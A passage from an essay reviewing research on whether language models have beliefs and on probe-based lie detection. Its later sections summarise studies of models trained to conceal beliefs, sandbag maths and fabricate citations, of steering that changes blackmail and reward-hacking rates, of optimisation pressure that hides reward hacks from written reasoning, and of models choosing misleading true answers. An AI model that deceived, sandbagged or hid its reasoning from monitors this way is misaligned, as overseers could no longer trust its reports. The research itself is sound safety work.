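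Uniformity is explicitly pragmatic, so whether a representation meets the requirement depends on the tools available. For instance, Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, perhaps because the model evaluates each of A and B before it evaluates "A and B". If researchers had a theory of which layer to read for each kind of sentence, the representation could count as highly uniform even though its layer varied.

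A model could therefore come to have a belief-like representation without changing at all, because researchers got better at reading it. That would be strange if the standards were meant to define belief, but it makes sense if they are meant to identify when the word is useful. A more serious problem is that a complicated enough rule could connect any collection of unrelated states, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how complicated the rule may be.

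### Use

The last standard requires the LLM to tend to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to say. The nephew's forecasts did not meet this standard. Researchers can test whether an LLM meets it by changing the state and seeing what happens to the output.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the test with an imaginary case. A user is leaving the house in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The LLM recommends the umbrella because it will keep the user dry. A researcher then finds the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it along the truth direction towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some temporary protection, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. In a second example, the researcher does the same to "75 is bigger than 50",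 and the model answers that a $75 record player is cheaper than a $50 one.

The advice gets worse, but someone who really thought umbrellas were useless might well choose the newspaper. If the model had started producing gibberish, the researcher would have learned only that the edit had damaged it.

However, the prediction that advice gets worse assumes that the model is trying to help. If it wanted the user to get wet, it might recommend the apple when it had a true belief about umbrellas, and the umbrella after the edit made that belief false. The edit would then improve the advice, because the umbrella would keep the user dry. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that honest and deceptive systems both do better with more true beliefs but use them differently, and that nobody has a good overall account of how an LLM decides what to output. The effect of an edit is easier to predict in grammar.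 If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are".

Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this kind. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, swapped the supposed marker of truth for the marker of falsehood, and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". This is a reasonable start, but a model could use a state to answer true-or-false questions but not to give advice. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence unclear on whether models use such states.

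The use and accuracy standards correspond closely to Harding's use and information conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein drop her misrepresentation condition as redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. The coherence and uniformity standards have no general counterpart for the grammatical properties that Harding discussed.

The phrase "in the way one relies on a belief" makes the use standard harder to meet, as work on emotion shows. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies all four standards to representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing these representations altered how often the model engaged in blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). Zare counts this as strong evidence of use in a weak sense, since it doesn't show that the states coordinate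 attention, memory and readiness to act as emotions do. The evidence for coherence is partial, and nobody has established uniformity across subjects. The accuracy standard doesn't apply to emotions, which can be appropriate to a situation but not true or false.

### Someone else's beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that meeting all four standards guarantees that a representation is a belief, and one of the alternatives to truth that they list suggests that it doesn't.

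Suppose an LLM has learned to predict what a well-read columnist thinks, and has an internal state that tracks whether she would accept a given sentence. If she is right about settled matters, the state is accurate. Researchers could test the state on questions she gets wrong, but a sufficiently well-informed columnist would get no settled question wrong. If she is consistent, the state is coherent, and if she has opinions about everything, it can be uniform. Only the remaining standard, use, could then rule the state out as a belief, and the test for use is the least developed of the four.

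The use standard would sometimes distinguish the model's beliefs from the columnist's. If researchers edit the state thought to represent her view of umbrellas and the model's advice stays the same, the advice did not depend on that state. If the advice gets worse, the model may use the state only when it writes in her voice, which would mean the state represents her beliefs. Or it may use the state for everything it does. Then it seems fair to say that her beliefs have become the model's own, just as the nephew's forecasts would become the uncle's if he started trading on them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to repeat the edit across many tasks, including ones where nobody asks the model for an opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no such comprehensive test exists.

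In practice, LLMs do adopt characters with their own beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three LLMs playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the resulting falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt.

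Friedman and Duede raise the related possibility that LLMs accept claims without believing them. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "accept" to mean treating a claim as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build her case on it while privately doubting it. Accepted claims guide action, are coherent to some degree and can cover any subject, so a state of acceptance could do well on the standards. But belief responds to evidence and stays fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Running the umbrella test once would not reveal this difference, so researchers would have to repeat it while varying the stakes and the evidence separately.

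### Does belief have to be inside?

A more basic objection is that internal representations are the wrong thing to assess. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* argues that belief depends entirely on how someone is disposed to act, feel and think. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is, for example, inclined to say so, refuse to wear them and recoil at the sight of them. An alien with all the same dispositions would share the belief, however different its internal structure. Schwitzgebel also points out that we care what a friend thinks of dungarees because we want to know what she would say, do and feel, not because we are interested in the underlying mechanism.

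On his view, a system without conscious experience is at best a borderline believer. He therefore defines "belief*" for AI systems, which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model believes* a claim if it:

- consistently affirms the claim when asked
- relies on it when it bears on something else
- rarely denies it
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
- keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence

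In March 2025 he judged that models contradicted themselves too often to meet these conditions in general, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. His example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so his judgment may no longer hold.

Herrmann and Levinstein concede that uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts like Schwitzgebel's, but reply that their standards are pragmatic and suited to the unusual evidence available about LLMs. Schwitzgebel is also a pragmatist, and says that an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the purpose is to predict what a model would do in situations that nobody can safely stage, an internal state may be the best available evidence of its dispositions, even if the belief consists in those dispositions.

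Friedman and Duede object that "under-the-hood" techniques are too fragile to establish what a model believes. In the Othello research, for example, results differed greatly depending on whether researchers labelled squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", and labels such as "true" and "widely believed by experts" could mislead in the same way. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour, and to vary the prompt, the tools available to the model, its training and how much of the conversation it can see. They still expect internal methods to contribute, but not to provide most of the evidence.

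This objection has become stronger since 2024, because agents now provide much more behaviour to study. But the standards are not purely internal, since testing for use means editing a state and then observing what the model does. Varying the context, as Friedman and Duede recommend, would much improve that test, which is the part of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that most needs work.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief must also be a state that is defective if it is false. Imagining something false, for example, is not a defect. In a model that has only been pre-trained, an internal state does its job if it helps to predict text, even if it misrepresents the world, so they argue that no state of such a model is a belief. Fine-tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a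 state of a pure text predictor as belief-like if it met their four standards, whatever training had selected it for. Their approach seems more useful for predicting what a model will do, because states with the same effects support the same predictions whatever their purpose.

### Stability over time

People's beliefs mostly stay the same from one day to the next and change in fairly predictable ways when they learn something. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns *E* should move to the credences she previously had conditional on *E*:

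P₁(*A*) = P₀(*A* | *E*)

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard applies only to beliefs held at one time. They hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable during training, when the weights are changing. They think it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to persist within a single conversation as the model receives new information. But they leave the question open because philosophers disagree about such requirements and the measuring techniques were still immature.

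Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, takes up this gap by considering chatbots that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The model may have changed its mind, but it may also have recomputed its reply or slipped into a different conversational role. Wu uses the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a belief must stay probable given anything compatible with the rest of what one believes. If the first answer expressed such a belief, the objection was compatible with all the model's other beliefs, and the model updated by the Bayesian rule, then a later, contrary answer could not express what it believed. The experiments on these reversals don't establish those assumptions, so a changed answer alone doesn't show a changed belief.

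In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn Leitgeb's idea into a measurement. They trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and treated these as what the model believes, disbelieves and suspends judgement on. For each believed statement *P*, they took every other statement *x* that the model did not disbelieve and probed the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is the share of these statements *x* that leave its probability above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of any statement the probe classed as believed. If *P* stays above it for 440 out of 500 statements, its stability is 0.88.

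They tested 12 LLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and word definitions. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. A statement's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The decoded probabilities almost never obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but they were usually close. The typical correction required to make them obey was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions.

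Dies and colleagues then paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked each model whether each statement was true and challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its first answer changed more, on average, for the less stable statements. The differences were small, with medians of 1 to 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was above zero in 11 combinations, below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24.

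This is modest evidence that the measure is related to how firmly a model holds a claim. It doesn't show that the probes detect beliefs, because they learned from labelled statements. The researchers also trained separate probes for each subject, so uniformity remains untested. The measure tests stability under suppositions at one moment, which Wu points out is not a complete account of how a belief should survive actual learning. Dies and colleagues note that stability is not always desirable, since a false belief that resisted all counter-evidence would be very stable.

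## From measuring belief to detecting lies

An internal state that met all four standards would show what a model believes. To catch a lie, a researcher would also have to compare that belief with the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest this would matter if a company used an LLM to interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and justify its recommendations.

Suppose one candidate, Ana, has managed a budget, and the model tells the hiring manager whether she has. The table shows which statements a perfect falsehood detector would flag and which a perfect lie detector would flag.

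| The model believes | The model says | The statement is | Falsehood detector | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has | She has | Honest and true | No flag | No flag |
| She has | She has not | A lie | Flag | Flag |
| She has not | She has not | An honest error | Flag | No flag |
| She has not | She has | A lie that happens to be true | No flag | Flag |

The two detectors agree whenever the model is right about Ana and disagree whenever it is wrong. Researchers who test a probe only on facts the model knows therefore can't tell which kind of detector they have. Azaria and Mitchell's title mentions lying, but they labeled sentences by whether they were true, so their probe could at best detect falsehoods. The opening of *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* also treats lying and hallucination together. Both mislead the user, but a hallucination is usually a confident error,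 and a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would not flag it.

The model could also mislead the manager without lying. If it had read in Ana's CV that she had managed a budget and never asked her about it, it could truthfully report that she said nothing in the interview about managing a budget. The manager would probably conclude that she had never managed one. A lie detector would have nothing to flag, because the model believes what it said.

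### What belief measurement could do for honesty

Herrmann and Levinstein hope that measuring belief will help detect deception and check whether a model's explanations match its actual reasons. For example, a hiring model might rely on race or gender but justify its recommendation on other grounds. They cite work by Zhou and Joachims showing that it is easy to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't reflect how it works. They also hope to check whether a model is being honest on questions whose answers nobody knows. This would require a representation uniform enough to trust on questions other than those used to test it.

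Reading beliefs would only partly solve the hiring problem. Suppose the model recommends against Ana and explains that another candidate has more experience. A probe might show that the model believes Ana is a woman and that the other candidate has more experience. Even if both beliefs are true, the probe wouldn't show which one led to the recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to change each representation separately and see whether the recommendation changed, as in the test for use. The explanation might also be wrong without being a lie, since the model may have no belief about why it made the recommendation.

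Herrmann and Levinstein say that belief measurement is not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, and not always necessary. In some settings, reliable estimates of uncertainty may be enough to justify trust. If 80% of the candidates to whom a model gives an 80% chance of doing well go on to do well, a company can rely on the model's forecasts without examining how it works internally, although this would not show whether the forecasts relied on gender. Other researchers try to build systems that don't deceive, or that are designed to be interpretable. Herrmann and Levinstein support these efforts, but expect belief measurement to play a core role because developers are rapidly producing models with neither property.

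True beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller, so knowing what a model believes about Ana is not enough to predict what it will recommend. This is less of a problem for lie detection, because a lie detector already has the model's statement and only has to compare it with the belief.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

By 2023 several teams had found that probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, and some described the difference as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. In one example, the question was whether the singer Sting is a police officer. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gave a probability of 0.9 that "yes" was wrong.

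They used "deception" only for cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe was confidently right. If the model was confidently wrong but the probe was unsure, they called the case "confabulation". They also looked for "heterogeneity", where the model and the probe did well on different questions.

They tested two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Only one set, a collection of true and false claims called CREAK, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that set. Most disagreements arose when either the model or the probe was uncertain.

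Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the probabilities from GPT-J's own answers and from the probe. On science exam questions, the answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and the average 90.5%. The answers evidently contained information that the probe had missed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads what the model really thinks while the answers merely conceal it.

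The probes also had the advantage of learning from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on the third set. This supports Levinstein and Herrmann's point that an accurate probe may be doing something with the embeddings that the LLM does not.

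These are old, weak models, and the team used a single prompt template per experiment, so the proportions are weak evidence about 2026 models. The warning about interpretation still applies. Liu and colleagues write that even their "deception" cases are necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

### Testing detectors on known lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) follows a common rule and counts a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it misjudged a statement it otherwise judges correctly. Researchers using this rule infer what the model believes while lying from what it says at other times. That is reasonable for trivia, but an instruction to play a character might lead the model to temporarily adopt the character's beliefs.

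Lies that come from training are harder to verify. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute consider a model that developers have trained to say that the sky is green. The model might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the claim, or have learned to say it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

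They also point out a circularity. Researchers who show that a model believes the opposite of what it says have already detected a lie, so they can test detectors only on lies they can expose in some other way.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models from two closely related LLMs, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, or made up citations about AI safety and denied it. During training, the team kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, clearly showed the hidden belief.

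They then checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. For example, they asked for French translations of sentences in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models built from Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of these cases, and those built from Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The team did not expect 100%, because a model could answer some questions properly without using the belief.

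The translation test resembles the use standard, since the belief guides the model's output when nobody has asked about it. The test doesn't identify an internal state that guides the output, but it is much better evidence than a false answer alone.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- a judge, in which another LLM reads the model's written reasoning and answer
- the Apollo probe, which learns from the model's internal states on simple facts under honest and deceptive instructions
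- the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's internal state as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- the Unrelated Questions classifier, which uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions unrelated to the topic

They first tested these detectors on lies induced by a prompt, using trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging and fits the earlier finding that larger models had more consistent truth directions.

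Detectors did much worse on the models the team had trained to lie. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
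|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. It failed partly because its cut-off for flagging lies had become almost useless.

The team also prompted ordinary models with the gender instructions instead of training them to behave that way. Apollo and Unrelated Questions still performed near chance, so the models' training cannot fully explain why the detectors failed. Both detectors had learned from lies about general facts, while the gender models lied about what they themselves knew. This looks like the lack of uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein worried about.

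The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its decline. The team had fitted a new probe to each trained model, so the decline didn't happen because an old probe no longer matched the new weights. But every version of the probe learned from prompted lies. It may have detected signs of following an instruction to lie, which may be absent when lying has become part of how the model normally behaves. Alternatively, some of the trained models may not have held the contrary belief when they answered. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their checks give only probabilistic evidence of belief, so even a perfect detector might not score 1.

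They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several but cannot yet support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. Among detectors that read at most one layer and none of the written reasoning, the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1. Suppose a detector caught 91% of lies and passed 91% of honest answers. Among 10,000 answers containing 100 lies, it would flag 91 lies and 891 honest answers, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

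### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

The judge's good result should be discounted somewhat, because the team selected training examples whose written reasoning revealed the belief. As Cooney and colleagues say, this favours a detector that reads the reasoning. The team also trained the models on this reasoning, so it might not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer. The translation and maths tests partly address this concern.

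Levinstein and Herrmann distrusted a model's reports about its own beliefs, and the same doubt applies to its written reasoning, which is also text the model produces. Written reasoning still seems better evidence than a reply to a direct question, because the model writes it before answering, and the answer can depend on it. But how much the reasoning reveals can change during training.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure directly on the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable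 run without access to the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

These figures show that a lack of incriminating text in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of honesty. But reward hacking is not the same as lying, so they don't measure how often a model that lies leaves this out of its reasoning. When a model does state a belief in its reasoning that contradicts its answer, that is still useful evidence, especially if the model acts on the belief elsewhere.

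### Misleading with true statements

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) begins with the American perjury case of Samuel Bronston. When asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he had not.

Berger tested whether LLMs could choose misleading answers of this kind. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. When asked to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times, and Mistral 7B only 22 times, fewer than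 expected by chance. Berger accepts that choosing from a list on instruction may be role-play or a reflex. The experiment therefore shows that two of the models could pick out misleading answers, but not that they would mislead people unprompted.

He then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, presented either alone or as replies to questions, and ran the probes on all three kinds of answer. The table shows how often each probe flagged an answer as false.

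| Model | Training sentences | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | In dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | In dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | In dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on sentences alone missed about half the misleading truths, as Berger had feared. Training on dialogues helped in all three models and reduced false alarms on honest answers.

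A probe that detected only truth should flag misleading truths no more often than other true statements, but these probes flagged them at least twice as often as honest answers. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may detect deceptiveness or what a statement does in a conversation. They might also be reacting to answers that don't fit the question, like the one about predators. Testing the probes on harmless but irrelevant answers would help to separate these explanations. Either way, the probes seem to respond to something other than truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann warned they might.

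A better probe would not answer Berger's main objection. Even a perfect reading of Bronston's beliefs would not have exposed his answer as a lie, because he believed what he said. Berger therefore proposes also looking for a model's representation of what its listener believes. Such representations caused problems for Contrast-Consistent Search, which could mistake a character's opinions for the model's own, but here researchers would be trying to find them. In Ana's case, a detector would have to find that the model believed she had managed a budget and expected the manager to conclude that she had not. Researchers would also need evidence that this expectation influenced what the model said, since the model might have foreseen the misunderstanding without trying to cause it.
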